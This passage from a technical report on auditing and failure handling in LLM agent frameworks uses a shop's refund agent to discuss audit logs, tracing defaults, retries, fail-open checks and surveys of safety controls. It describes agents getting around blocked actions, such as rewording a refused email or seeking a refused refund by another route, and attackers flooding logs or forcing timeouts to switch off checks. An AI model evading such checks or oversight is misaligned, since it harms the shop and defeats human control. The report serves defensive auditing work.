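The record should include the facts behind the decision because they can change. If the customer later adds a new card to the account, the order page may no longer show what `check_refund` compared. For a refund that a manager approved, the entry would also need the manager's identity, the time of the approval and the hash of the approved refund. The record format in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a count of how often the agent has used an approval, which would show whether one approval was used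 for two payments.

Existing logs often lack this information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study that replayed agents' recorded runs through an automated rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. For rules that depended on earlier events, the checker could therefore only flag risky types of action.

Logs need to include refused calls too, since they may be the best evidence of an attack. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log records only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it.

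An audit log can easily omit refusals by accident. LangChain's callbacks report when a tool starts and ends, but a tool that `check_refund` blocks never starts, so a log built only on those two events would have no entry for the $4,000 request. The shop should write the audit entry inside the hook, where the request, the payment record and the decision are all available.

### What the frameworks record by default

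OpenAI's SDK records the most without any setup. Tracing is on by default in ordinary server use. OpenAI's *Tracing* explains that the SDK sends traces in batches to OpenAI, where the integrator can view them on a dashboard. The traces include the inputs and outputs of model and function calls unless the integrator turns this off. In August 2026, SigNoz's *OpenAI Agents SDK Observability* still described OpenAI's dashboard as the default destination.

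The customer's email and the refund's destination therefore appear on the dashboard, where any colleague with access can read them. If the shop uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI already receives this text to run the model, but the trace is an additional stored copy. Tracing isn't available to organizations that use OpenAI's service under a Zero Data Retention policy.

The integrator can disable tracing, replace the destination, or set `trace_include_sensitive_data` to `False`, which keeps the spans but leaves out their inputs and outputs. These settings may cover less than an integrator expects. In *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools* (August 2025), panilya reported that data from agents used as tools still appeared. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sensitive data in logs*, a user had turned off tracing and set two other variables to keep data out of logs, but still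 found it on the dashboard's Logs page. Those two variables probably control only the SDK's local log messages, not what OpenAI's service stores. An integrator who changes the settings should run a test conversation and check the dashboard.

Google ADK uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces and other measurements, so the integrator can send the data to Google Cloud, another company's service or the shop's own server. Google's *Agent activity traces* shows how to configure the destination. It lists the tool's name and the AI system as key attributes of a tool span, but not the arguments. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI advise against capturing prompts and replies by default. Google Cloud's *Instrument ADK applications with OpenTelemetry* also recommends keeping message content out of ADK's spans, because it may contain personal data and may exceed size limits.

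This caution can also remove information that an audit needs. According to Google Cloud's *Set up tracing*, a single setting controls whether Google's hosted agent service records prompts, responses and user IDs. A shop that leaves the setting off to protect customers' messages also loses the record of which user was involved.

ADK's optional plugin for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, comes closer to an audit log. Google's *BigQuery Agent Analytics* lists separate event types for confirmation prompts and a field that records whether a tool came from a local function, an MCP server or another agent. Google Cloud's *Use BigQuery agent analytics* mentions audit services among the programs that might read the events. But caohy1988's *BigQuery Agent Analytics Plugin* reported in March 2026 that the plugin stored failed tool calls with the status "OK", so anyone searching the table for errors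 would have missed them.

LangChain's hosted service for traces is LangSmith. The table covers all nine products, with the date of the information for each.

| Framework | Without configuration | How the integrator can keep a record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain and LangGraph (2025 releases) | Callbacks fire, but nothing stores them | LangSmith, with an environment variable and a key, or a callback handler |
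| OpenAI Agents SDK (April 2026) | Sends traces to OpenAI, with inputs and outputs | The default traces, or a custom trace processor |
| Google ADK (August 2026) | No export to an outside service | OpenTelemetry or the BigQuery plugin |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (2025 releases) | No export | OpenTelemetry, with a separate switch for message content |
| CrewAI (2025 releases) | Events inside the program; anonymous usage statistics go to CrewAI | An event listener or CrewAI's tracing |
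| LlamaIndex (2025 releases) | Events inside the program | An event handler |
| Pydantic AI (2025 releases) | No export | OpenTelemetry, with message content unless the integrator excludes it |
| Strands Agents (2025 releases) | No export | OpenTelemetry |
| Claude Agent SDK (2025 releases) | A transcript of each session on the local disk | OpenTelemetry, including an event for each permission decision |

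The Strands Agents tracing module, documented in *strands.telemetry.tracer*, sends traces to any service that accepts OpenTelemetry's standard format. The Claude Agent SDK's permission event is unusual because it shows whether the user or a configured rule made the decision. None of the defaults in the table protects a stored record against later changes.

### Lost and shortened records

Even with tracing switched on, the span for a particular refund may be missing, because some services keep only a sample of traces to save money. LangSmith's 2025 releases had a setting for sampling. At a rate of 10%, the trace of a fraudulent refund would have a 90% chance of being missing.

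Logs and traces can cut off the ends of long entries. In December 2025, the default limit for text in Google's BigQuery plugin was about 500,000 characters. The plugin cuts off anything longer unless the integrator sets up separate storage. *fix(tracing): truncate oversized span input/output for OpenAI ingest* (OiPunk, 2026) proposed a similar cut for traces sent to OpenAI, with a marker where text was missing. A refund request is far too short to be affected, but an email with a customer's full order history attached might be long enough.

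Records are also lost when queues overflow. OpenTelemetry's usual batch processor holds up to 2,048 spans in memory and then drops new ones, according to OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance*. The BigQuery handler described in LangChain's *Google BigQuery* holds up to 10,000 events before it discards new ones. An attacker could try to exploit this by flooding the agent with requests just before the refund. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists flooding among the problems its design doesn't solve.

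The most serious gap is that traces can be lost when the process crashes. OpenAI's SDK exports traces every few seconds, or sooner if the queue grows large, and once more when the program exits. If the server loses power one second after the agent issues a refund, the payment stands but its span may be lost. The integrator can call `flush_traces()` to force an export at the end of a job, but a crash between the refund and that call can still lose the span.

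The shop can close this gap by writing two audit entries to durable storage, one before it pays the refund and one afterward with the result. If the program crashes in between, the first entry will have no matching result, and the accountant will know to check that refund with the payment provider.

### Hash chains

The accountant also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log since the refund. A hash chain makes changes detectable. Each entry contains a hash that the program computes from the entry's own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

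*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash and *H* is the hash function. Suppose entry 42 records a $4,000 refund and a dishonest employee changes the amount to $40. The stored hash of entry 42 no longer matches its contents. If the employee replaces that hash as well, entry 43 no longer matches, because its hash depended on the old one. Replacing the hash of entry 43 causes the same mismatch in entry 44, and so on to the end of the log.

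An employee who can write to the whole log can change an entry and quickly recompute every later hash. The employee could also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. To catch either change, somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest hash. The shop could email it to its accountants every night.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can edit entries unnoticed. At level 1, the log accepts additions but no deletions or reordering, and at level 2 a hash chain links the entries. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without relying on the shop's system. The signing key must be out of the agent's reach, or a compromised agent could sign a false history. Signing an old log doesn't help much, because the signature can't show that the log was unaltered before it was signed.

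A valid chain doesn't prove the program recorded everything. If a developer adds a step that calls the payment function directly, without the hook, the refund leaves no entry and the chain remains valid. The shop can check for this by comparing its log with the payment provider's own list, matching payments by idempotency key. A payment without an audit entry means some path bypasses the log. For other actions, such as reading a customer's address, there may be no outside list to compare against.

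A chain can also preserve a false entry. In the replay study described earlier, one planted line of text defeated a simple check of where data came from in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The shop's program should therefore fill in the authority, rule and approver fields without input from the model, just as it writes the refund policy.

### Measuring auditability

Nian and colleagues try to measure whether a record is good enough for an audit. They argue that an auditor has to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If the record can't support one of these findings, the verdict is incomplete or unreliable.

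Action coverage measures the share of an agent's actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity measures the share of required details that each entry contains. Suppose a shop's agent makes 500 calls in a day and all of them are logged, but each entry contains only two of the five fields an auditor needs. Action coverage is then 1, and record fidelity is 0.4. Other measures cover the share of a run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that appear in the log, and the share of actions that an auditor can trace back through every agent to the person who started the task.

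A policy check can find that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record can't settle the matter. Suppose a shop requires a manager to approve refunds above $100. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can check this rule from the log, however many entries it has. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this follows almost directly from the definitions, but it leads to useful advice. The shop should list its rules first, then make sure the log has the fields needed to check each one.

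To calculate the coverage measures, the shop has to know how many actions took place, and an incomplete log can't provide that number. Nian and colleagues don't say how to tell a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded, or what scores are good enough.

Their most useful experiment tested Aegis, a tool some of them built that checks calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. It supports 14 agent frameworks. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, which is small compared with a model call of a second or more. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At the shop's volume, that would mean about six false alarms a day. Aegis recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation, so a refund that began at the front desk might appear to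 start with the billing agent.

The evidence that existing projects lack auditability is weaker. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 64% of them in tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security weaknesses rather than missing logs, and none of the six projects is among the frameworks compared here. The scanner can also raise many false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an AI assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw's plugin design is deliberately permissive. The researchers built all the tools they used in their experiments, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent.

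One method for auditing agents without logs hides statistical signals in the text they generate. In tests with four to six agents, it correctly identified the agent behind about 82% to 87% of the text. This could help an auditor identify which agent wrote a misleading email, but it can't show where a refund was sent if nobody recorded the destination.

### Personal data in the log

An audit log must record exact arguments, which often contain personal data. The refund record includes an account number, and an entry for `send_email` may include a customer's name, address and purchases. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require companies to limit the personal data they collect and how long they keep it. Nian and colleagues recognize the conflict but don't work out a solution.

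Leaving out all the arguments protects customers but weakens the audit. With sensitive data excluded, an OpenAI trace still shows that the agent called `issue_refund`, but not how much it paid or where the money went, so the accountant can't check whether the refund went to the original card.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests storing fixed identifiers in the main log as keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and putting the full text and tool arguments in a separate store that is encrypted or has restricted access. The shop could treat account numbers the same way as the identifiers. An ordinary hash would give little protection, because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values and a computer can quickly try them all. An auditor with the key can still hash the account number in the payment record and check whether it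 matches the log. The amount should stay readable, since the auditor has to compare it with a limit.

This split also lets the shop delete a customer's details. Removing them from a chained entry would break the chain, but if the chain contains only a keyed hash of them, the shop can delete them from the separate store and the chain remains valid. The log would still show that version 12 of the refund rule blocked a $4,000 payment, but not the account number. The shop also has to delete the copies in its traces, including any that OpenAI's SDK sent to the dashboard by default.

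## What happens when a tool, a check or a run fails

In the shop's audit log, a refund entry with no matching result means something failed between the decision to pay and the payment provider's reply. The payment tool may have raised an error or timed out, or the server may have lost power. A safety check that crashes before it returns a verdict is harder to find in a log, and so is an agent that keeps calling tools without finishing. Frameworks have settings for all of these failures, but some settings that make an agent more reliable also make it more likely to pay the same refund twice.

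### Errors from tools

When the payment service is down, `issue_refund` raises an exception, Python's signal that a function couldn't finish. The framework can send the error to the model as text or let the exception stop the run.

When a tool fails, OpenAI's SDK sends the error to the model by default, according to the software company CallSphere. The integrator can change the message with the `failure_error_function` setting. If the integrator sets `timeout=10` on a tool, the SDK cancels the function after ten seconds and reports a failure to the agent.

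LangChain's Python version treats errors differently depending on their cause. According to LangChain's *ToolNode*, if the model supplied invalid arguments, it receives a description of the problem and can correct them, for example by changing "eighty" to 80. If the tool itself fails, `ToolNode` re-raises the exception, which normally ends the run. Agents made with `create_agent` behave the same way. According to a comment in LangChain's test code, republished by Supermodel, the default doesn't catch a `ValueError` from a tool. The integrator can have `ToolNode` return all errors to the model, only certain types, or none.

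Sending errors to the model often lets the run continue. If the model mistypes order 7310 as 7130 and `lookup_order` finds nothing, it may correct the number from the customer's message and try again. If the error stopped the run instead, staff would have to handle the request.

But a refusal from `check_refund` reaches the model in the same form, as a tool message with an error status. A model that treats the refusal as a fault may look for another way to finish the task, such as emailing the accounts department to request a payment to account 20886103. A reply such as "Refused by policy. Do not try another method" helps only if the model obeys it, so every tool that can move money needs its own check.

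Ordinary code can make the same mistake. AWS recommends fallback chains for critical tools, in which a second tool takes over when the first fails. If the shop's code counted a refusal as a failure, the chain would pass the refused refund to the next payment tool.

Error text can also leak information. An exception may contain a database password or a customer's address, which the model could repeat in an email. The shop should write a short replacement message for the model and keep the original in a log with restricted access.

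### Timeouts and double payments

After a timeout, the shop doesn't know whether the refund went through. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a larger shop pays 1,000 refunds a day, and 1% of them time out after the provider has sent the money but before its reply arrives. The shop's program records ten failures. If it automatically retries each one, the provider pays ten customers twice:

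1,000 × 0.01 = 10 double payments a day.

At $80 each, that would cost the shop $800 a day, or about $292,000 a year.

ScopeGate requires an idempotency key for every refund. The key lets the provider recognise a retry and return the first result instead of paying again.

This works only if the retry has the same key. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* warns against generating a key inside the step that makes the payment, because a retry runs the whole step again:

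```python
# A new key on every attempt, so the provider pays again
key = str(uuid4())

# The same key on every attempt, so the provider pays once
key = f"refund-{state['ticket_id']}-{state['item_id']}"
```

If nothing in the saved state identifies the refund, an earlier step can generate the key, as long as LangGraph saves it before the payment step starts.

The ID of the tool call would be a poor key. If the model receives "timed out" as text, it may request the refund again, and the new request has a new ID. This can cause a double payment even if the integrator has turned off all automatic retries. A key made from the ticket and the item covers both automatic retries and repeat requests from the model. If the key were made from the order number alone, the provider would treat a second, legitimate refund on the same order as a repeat and not pay it.

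LangGraph's Python version retries a step only if the integrator attaches a retry policy to it. By default, the policy doesn't retry errors that usually indicate a bug, such as `ValueError`. For errors from popular HTTP libraries, it retries only server errors (5xx status codes). LangChain also makes retries opt-in in JavaScript.

LangGraph retries some timeouts but not others. LangChain lists `OSError` and its subtypes, which include Python's built-in `TimeoutError`, among the errors that LangGraph doesn't retry. But LangGraph does retry its own `NodeTimeoutError`, which it raises when a step exceeds a time limit set by the developer. If a payment step has a retry policy, adding a ten-second limit may therefore cause a slow payment to be made twice.

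LangChain advises integrators to treat a missing reply as an unknown outcome and ask the provider what happened before doing anything else. If a provider doesn't accept idempotency keys, a payment should go in a step that LangGraph doesn't retry. OpenAI gives similar advice for its hosted Agents API. The integrator should save each function's result under its session, turn and call ID. If a function may have succeeded without its result being saved, the integrator should check the outcome before running it again.

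LlamaIndex also lets integrators set a retry policy for each workflow step. According to LlamaIndex's *Retry steps*, once the policy allows no more retries, the exception makes the whole workflow fail unless the integrator has declared an error handler.

### Checks that crash

Suppose the order database is down for a minute, and `find_order` raises an exception inside `check_refund`. The check can't produce a result, so the refund either doesn't run, if the check fails closed, or runs unchecked, if it fails open.

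LangChain, Microsoft Agent Framework and Pydantic AI let a hook wrap the tool call. If an exception occurs before the hook calls the handler, the tool does not run, although the agent may fail.

With other kinds of hook, the outcome depends on how the framework handles the exception. In the 2025 releases of Google ADK and Strands, an exception in a callback ended the run before the tool started. An exception in one of OpenAI's tool guardrails did the same. But an exception in a parallel input guardrail could come after the payment had been made.

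CrewAI documents `HookAborted` as the exception that blocks a call, so another exception, such as a database error, may not block it. In LlamaIndex, the check sits inside the tool function, so an exception in the check stops the payment if the check runs first. In Claude Code's 2025 releases, a hook script blocked a call by exiting with code 2. A Python script that crashes exits with code 1, so a crashed hook let the call continue.

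Some security add-ons fail open by design. Cisco's DefenseClaw has separate settings for an unreachable gateway and an invalid response, and Cisco's *Fail modes* says both fail open by default. An integrator who changes only one setting is still exposed to the other failure. Arcjet warns that a direct call to its `guard()` function also fails open, so an "allow" doesn't prove that the rules ran. The integrator has to check `hasFailedOpen()` as well.

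cdot65's *Design Decisions* gives a reason for this choice in an add-on for Cursor, a code editor. The add-on allows prompts and responses through after any error, even if its configuration file is missing, because blocking a developer's work over an infrastructure problem is "unacceptable". That is a defensible choice for a scanner that checks a programmer's prompts all day. For refunds it seems wrong, since a short delay costs little and a payment to a stranger is hard to recover. An attacker may also be able to cause the error. If a very long email makes the check time out, the attacker can switch off a fail-open check at will.

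The shop can make its own hook fail closed by catching the error:

```python
try:
    order = find_order(request.state["order_id"])
except Exception:
    return ToolMessage(
        content="Refund not made: the payment check is unavailable.",
        tool_call_id=call["id"],
        status="error",
    )
```

Only the lookup belongs in the `try` block. If the block also contained `handler(request)`, a timeout after a successful payment would produce the message "Refund not made". The block would also catch the exception that LangGraph uses to pause for a person's approval.

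The shop should test this by making `find_order` fail on purpose and confirming that no request reaches the payment provider. A check can also be missing. Arcjet notes that its helper functions have different names in different frameworks, so a team that copies one from an old project may have a check that never runs.

### Resuming after a crash

If the server loses power, the agent loses everything in its memory. LangGraph can resume the run only if the integrator has added a checkpointer that saves the agent's state in durable storage.

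LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three modes for saving:

| Mode | When LangGraph saves | What a crash can lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `exit` | When the run ends, fails or pauses for a person | Everything since the run started or resumed |
| `async` | While the next step runs | Possibly the latest step |
| `sync` | Before the next step starts | Work in the current step |

The `sync` mode is slower but is the sensible choice for refunds, and LangChain recommends it for saving a generated idempotency key before a payment.

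Even in `sync` mode, LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from its first line, as it does after a pause for approval. Suppose one step pays the refund, updates the order and emails the customer. If the server dies just before the email, LangGraph repeats the first two actions before sending it, and may pay a second refund.

Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* makes the same criticism of LangGraph and Google ADK, using the example of a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. Restate sells a competing product, but LangChain gives the same warning about its own LangGraph. LangChain recommends putting each action in a separate task, because LangGraph saves the result of a completed task and reuses it when the run resumes. But a task that started and didn't finish still runs again, so the payment needs an idempotency key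 even if it has its own task.

Code in a step can't reliably detect that it is running for a second time. Anthony asked about this in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* on LangChain's forum, while using LangGraph 1.1.2, and was told that no supported method existed. An internal flag changes when a run resumes, but also on a retry. It is safer for the shop to ask the payment provider whether the refund exists.

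According to Strands Agents, when a run resumes after pausing for a person, the interrupted tool or hook also executes again, so any action before the pause can happen twice.

Some state can't be saved. Temporal, which makes software for long-running workflows, has a plugin for Google ADK. If the worker process that holds a set of tools in memory dies, the plugin can't recreate that state and raises an error for the integrator's program to handle.

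Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, tested resumption in LangChain's harness, Deep Agents. Pending approval requests survived when the researchers rebuilt the graph with the same saved state, but were lost when they rebuilt it with an empty store. When each tool call saved its own result, resuming didn't repeat a finished edit. The researchers then put a finished edit and one awaiting approval in the same step, which LangChain warns against. Resuming repeated the finished edit whether the reviewer approved or rejected the other one.

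### Failures without an error message

Most reported framework bugs are less obvious than an exception or a crash. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Modern LLM Agent Frameworks* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 998 GitHub bug reports about CrewAI and LangChain from December 2023 to January 2026. In 78% of the reports, the framework kept running but did something wrong. Crashes accounted for 10%, failures to install or start for 7%, and hung runs for 2%.

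The researchers sorted the causes into 15 categories. Developers' misuse of a framework's programming interface accounted for 33% of reports, and incompatible changes to that interface for 22%. Mismatches between the documentation and the software came next, at 8%. About 88% of the reports concerned the stage in which an agent plans and uses tools, but this stage covers so much of an agent's work that the figure is weak evidence about tools in particular.

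These are shares of the reports that maintainers labelled as bugs, so they don't show how often an agent fails. The study also has no category for broken safety checks. The closest category, with only four reports, covers frameworks that accept a setting but ignore it or don't enforce it. Such failures may be rare, or people may seldom notice them.

An expanded version, *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, covers 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks. In a sample of 1,000 reports from four of them, crashes made up 5.5%, compared with 51.4% in earlier research on deep-learning frameworks. Ignored settings and inputs made up 3.7%. An alarm triggered only by crashes would miss most of these bugs.

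Xia and colleagues studied five harnesses and fourteen independently written plugins, and found that routine operations can silently bypass safety controls. In one harness, switching a policy plugin from observing to enforcing placed it after the plugin that asked for approval. A simulated operator then approved an edit that the policy prohibited, and the edit ran without the policy check. In another harness, saving a standing permission for edits also let them run without the check, because the policy plugin reviewed only requests that still needed approval.

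The plugins all stayed active and gave no warning. In one test, an AI model completed a programming task and passed all 390 existing tests, although the policy plugin had checked none of its edits after the switch. Turning the approval plugin off and on again restored the check, but the next switch removed it. Two other plugins tracked which text came from untrusted sources, and both lost this information when the harness reloaded them after a settings change.

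Xia and colleagues chose their cases to expose such problems, so the results don't show how common the problems are. Most of the results concern harnesses rather than frameworks, but one applies directly to LangChain's approval middleware. When other middleware sent the agent straight to the step that runs tools, the batched mode let calls run without approval, or after a rejection, in four of six test workflows. The per-call mode enforced approval in all nine of its workflows, which is another reason to use it for refunds.

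After any upgrade or settings change, the shop should attempt a test refund that its policy forbids, because a refund that the policy allows looks the same whether or not the check ran.

### Runs that don't finish

An agent can also get stuck, for example by looking up the same order again and again because the answer never contains what it needs, so most of the frameworks limit the length of a run. The table also shows what happens when a tool raises an ordinary exception. The defaults may have changed since the dates given.

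| Framework | Tool raises an exception | Default limit on a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain and LangGraph (Python) | The run stops, except for invalid arguments | 25 graph steps (October 2025) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The model receives an error message | 10 turns (version 0.6.0, 2025) |
| Google ADK (2025 releases) | The run stops, unless a plugin handles the error | 500 model calls |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (2025 releases) | The model receives an error message | 40 rounds in .NET |
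| CrewAI (2025 releases) | The model receives an error message | 20 iterations, according to the documentation |
| LlamaIndex (2025 releases) | The model receives an error message | 20 iterations |
| Pydantic AI (2025 releases) | The run stops, unless the tool asks the model to retry | 50 model requests |
| Strands Agents (2025 releases) | The model receives an error message | None |
| Claude Agent SDK (2025 releases) | The model receives an error message | None, with optional limits on turns and spending |

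A turn in OpenAI's SDK is one model reply and the tool calls in it. According to OpenAI, the runner raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error if a run exceeds its turn limit. The default is ten turns, according to a copy of the reference published by Tessl. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes the equivalent error in LangGraph, which counts graph steps. In *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, UK59 reported reaching the limit of 25 steps. A simple agent uses one step for the model and another for its tools, so this allows about twelve rounds of tool calls.

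These limits stop endless loops, but they don't limit refunds. If each model reply contains five refund requests, ten turns allow fifty refunds.

They are also a poor limit on spending. The framework normally sends the whole conversation to the model on every turn, so later turns cost more. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, then *n* turns send a total of

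2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

Ten turns send 110,000 tokens and 100 turns send 10.1 million, which costs about 92 times as much. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which reduces the difference. Integrators could opt in to a token limit in Pydantic AI's 2025 releases and to a dollar budget in the Claude Agent SDK.

A run that reaches its limit may already have done something important. In the OpenAI forum thread *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer couldn't retrieve the last tool result after the error. nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, described the same problem in LangChain's JavaScript version. If the shop's agent pays a refund on its ninth turn and hits the limit on its tenth, the customer gets the money but no reply. A member of staff who then starts a new run may cause a second payment. OpenAI's JavaScript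 SDK lets the integrator supply an error handler that receives the run's history and can use it to write a reply.

LangGraph's time limits apply to one attempt at one step, so they don't limit the whole run. They include a hard limit and an idle limit, which restarts whenever the step makes progress. By default, any text from the model counts as progress, so a step that keeps producing useless text never reaches the idle limit. The integrator can set default limits for a whole graph, but nested graphs don't inherit them. A developer who moves a payment step into a nested graph could remove its time limit without noticing.

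### Stopping a run and undoing its actions

Suppose an employee notices a suspicious refund and wants to stop the agent. In LangGraph 1.2 and later, the shop's program can call `request_drain()`, which saves the agent's state and stops the run after the current step. If that step is retrying a payment, the retries continue until the payment succeeds or the attempts run out. If the program has to stop by a certain time, LangChain suggests adding a time limit and cancelling the task. In its 2025 releases, OpenAI's SDK could cancel a streamed run either immediately or after the current turn. An immediate stop in the middle of a payment, like a timeout, leaves the shop unsure whether the payment went through.

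Stopping an agent doesn't bring back money it has already sent. LangGraph can return an agent to an earlier saved state, but this doesn't change the payment provider's records. The Claude Agent SDK's 2025 releases could restore files that the agent had changed with the SDK's editing tools, but they couldn't undo changes made by shell commands or anything outside the computer.

The nearest thing to undoing an outside action is compensation, in which the program takes a second action to offset the first. LangGraph supports this with error handlers, which run after a step has failed and used up its retries. In one of LangChain's examples, a failed `charge_payment` step leads to `refund_payment`. The handler may refund money that the shop never received, so LangChain tells integrators to check first with the provider whether the charge went through.

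Reversing a refund is harder. The shop would have to charge the customer again, which may require their consent. If the $4,000 went to an attacker, the shop would have to ask the payment provider or the bank to recover it. An error handler wouldn't run in that case, because the payment step succeeded.

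## How many agent systems have these controls, and how many switch them on

The shop can use any of the eight frameworks to build a check that refuses the $4,000 refund. It is hard to find out how many other integrators have done so, because their code is usually private. Three surveys from 2026 count safety controls in public agent software. They cover coding harnesses and finished applications far more than libraries, so they show how common a control is among public projects but not how many businesses check their agents' payments.

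### Isolation and audit logs in 70 projects

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 agent projects from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. Wei uses "harness" loosely for all the software around a model, so the sample ranges from OpenAI's Codex to small personal assistants. A project normally needed only about 500 lines of code to qualify. AI agents collected evidence from each project under a fixed procedure, and human researchers made the final judgments. In a second check of 15 projects, the researchers initially agreed on 94% of the entries.

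Wei found no record of security events in 40% of the projects. Another 35% had basic text logs, 20% had structured records with details such as the time and the user, and 5% had logs designed to reveal tampering, for example by using a hash chain. Only the records in the last two groups, a quarter of the projects, would be of much use to the shop's accountant.

Isolation was more common. Only 17% of the projects ran tools on the host computer with no isolation. In 45%, tools ran in a separate process, which is a fairly weak barrier. Another 31% used containers, which restrict the files and network addresses a program can reach, and 7% used a WebAssembly sandbox, which gives code only the permissions the host program grants.

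Wei found that the most capable projects did not consistently have the strongest controls. Some gave their agents wide powers with little oversight, while others had strict controls around a narrow set of functions. An integrator therefore can't assume that software with a long feature list also has good approval controls or logs. Wei also recorded how each project handles approval, but gives no percentages.

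The percentages are approximate, since 35% of 70 projects would be 24.5. Wei's figures for features that occur together have a more serious problem. Wei reports that 89% of the projects combine containers with policy engines, which check actions against written rules. But only 31% use containers, so at most 31% can have both.

Wei also gives this pair a lift of 3.4. Lift measures how much more often two features occur together than they would by chance:

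lift = *P*(both) / (*P*(container) × *P*(policy engine))

According to Wei, 100% of the projects with containers have a policy engine, compared with 23% of the others. The share of all projects with a policy engine would then be

0.31 × 1.00 + 0.69 × 0.23 ≈ 0.47,

and the lift would be 1/0.47, or about 2.1. A lift of 3.4 would mean that only 29% of all projects have a policy engine, which is less than the 31% that use containers and supposedly all have one. The figures for MCP have the same fault. Wei classifies 14% of the projects as built mainly around MCP, yet reports that 62% combine this design with strong tool discovery. Containers and policy engines may well go together, but nobody should quote these numbers as a measure of how strongly.

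The sample also limits what the survey can show about frameworks. It includes none of the eight compared here, although it includes LangChain's Deep Agents harness and a leaked copy of Claude Code's source. Sixteen of the 70 projects are variants of the AI assistant OpenClaw or related to it, so nearly a quarter may share some design decisions.

### Defaults in 40 coding harnesses

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu et al.) also records whether each control is on by default. It examines 40 coding harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed, as they stood on 31 August 2026. The open-source ones needed at least 1,000 GitHub stars to be included, so the sample leaves out the small projects that Wei covered.

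The survey covers ten mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses, for a total of 400 combinations. Seven are forms of permission scoping: lists of allowed commands, lists of blocked commands, limits on file access, limits on network access, permissions for MCP tools, a read-only mode, and restrictions on projects that the user hasn't marked as trusted. The other three are audit logging, filters for prompt injection, and automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking. The survey doesn't cover failure handling.

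Three language models and two researchers rated every combination independently, and a rating needed three of the five votes. In 18 cases no rating had a majority, so the researchers settled them by discussion. The two researchers agreed closely where both gave a definite rating, more closely than the three models did.

The raters confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 of the 400 combinations and missing in 83. They couldn't settle the other 112, so the true share present could be anywhere from 51% to 79%. Most of the uncertainty comes from closed products, where 53% of the ratings were "unknown", compared with 16% for open-source harnesses. A company that buys a closed harness often can't tell from public material which protections the harness has.

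Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 (53%) were opt-in, 64 were on by default but users could switch them off, and 32 were always on. Opt-in mechanisms are off until someone enables them. They include automatic approval, which is a risk when it is on, so off is the safer default. Of the 30 harnesses that have automatic approval, 26 leave it off by default. Excluding automatic approval, 83 of the remaining 175 mechanisms (47%) were opt-in.

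Read-only mode also inflates the opt-in share. It was opt-in in 30 of the 31 harnesses that have it, because a coding agent can't write code in read-only mode. If we leave it out as well, 53 of 144 mechanisms (37%) are opt-in, so most of the confirmed protections that could stay on during ordinary work are on by default.

Whether a control is on by default varies by mechanism. Permissions for MCP tools were on by default in 22 of the 29 harnesses that had them. Only four harnesses were confirmed to have filters for prompt injection, while 13 lacked them and 23 were unknown.

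Frameworks leave more to the integrator because all their pre-execution hooks and most of their approval flows are opt-in. The 37% figure therefore doesn't measure how many LangChain agents have a working control.

### Why the surveys disagree about audit logs

The two surveys' figures on audit logging conflict less than they seem to, because they have different denominators. Wei found no audit trail in 40% of projects, so 60% had at least a basic one. Zhu and colleagues found that 20 of 22 audit logs were on by default, but those 22 are only the harnesses with a confirmed log, or 55% of the 40 surveyed. Of the other 18, one had no log and 17 were unknown.

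The surveys also define an audit log differently. Zhu and colleagues counted session recording, such as a setting in the Qwen Code harness that saves chats, although a saved session is closer to a trace than to an audit log. Wei put basic logs and structured logs in separate categories.

The surveys' different samples probably matter too. In a popular coding harness, saved sessions have uses besides auditing, such as letting users continue earlier work. A small personal assistant may have no such feature. Neither survey tested whether an outsider could reconstruct an action from the records, so the shop would have to check that itself with a test refund.

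### Approval, isolation and tests in 157 projects

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a larger sample of 157 open-source projects. All had at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026 and let a model trigger actions such as running commands or editing files. Nearly half were coding assistants or other tools for automating software work. The rest included personal assistants, research agents and agents that control a browser.

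In 148 of the projects, the agent could run commands on the host computer. The researchers counted how many of these had each type of control:

| Control | Projects | Share of the 148 |
| --- | --- | --- |
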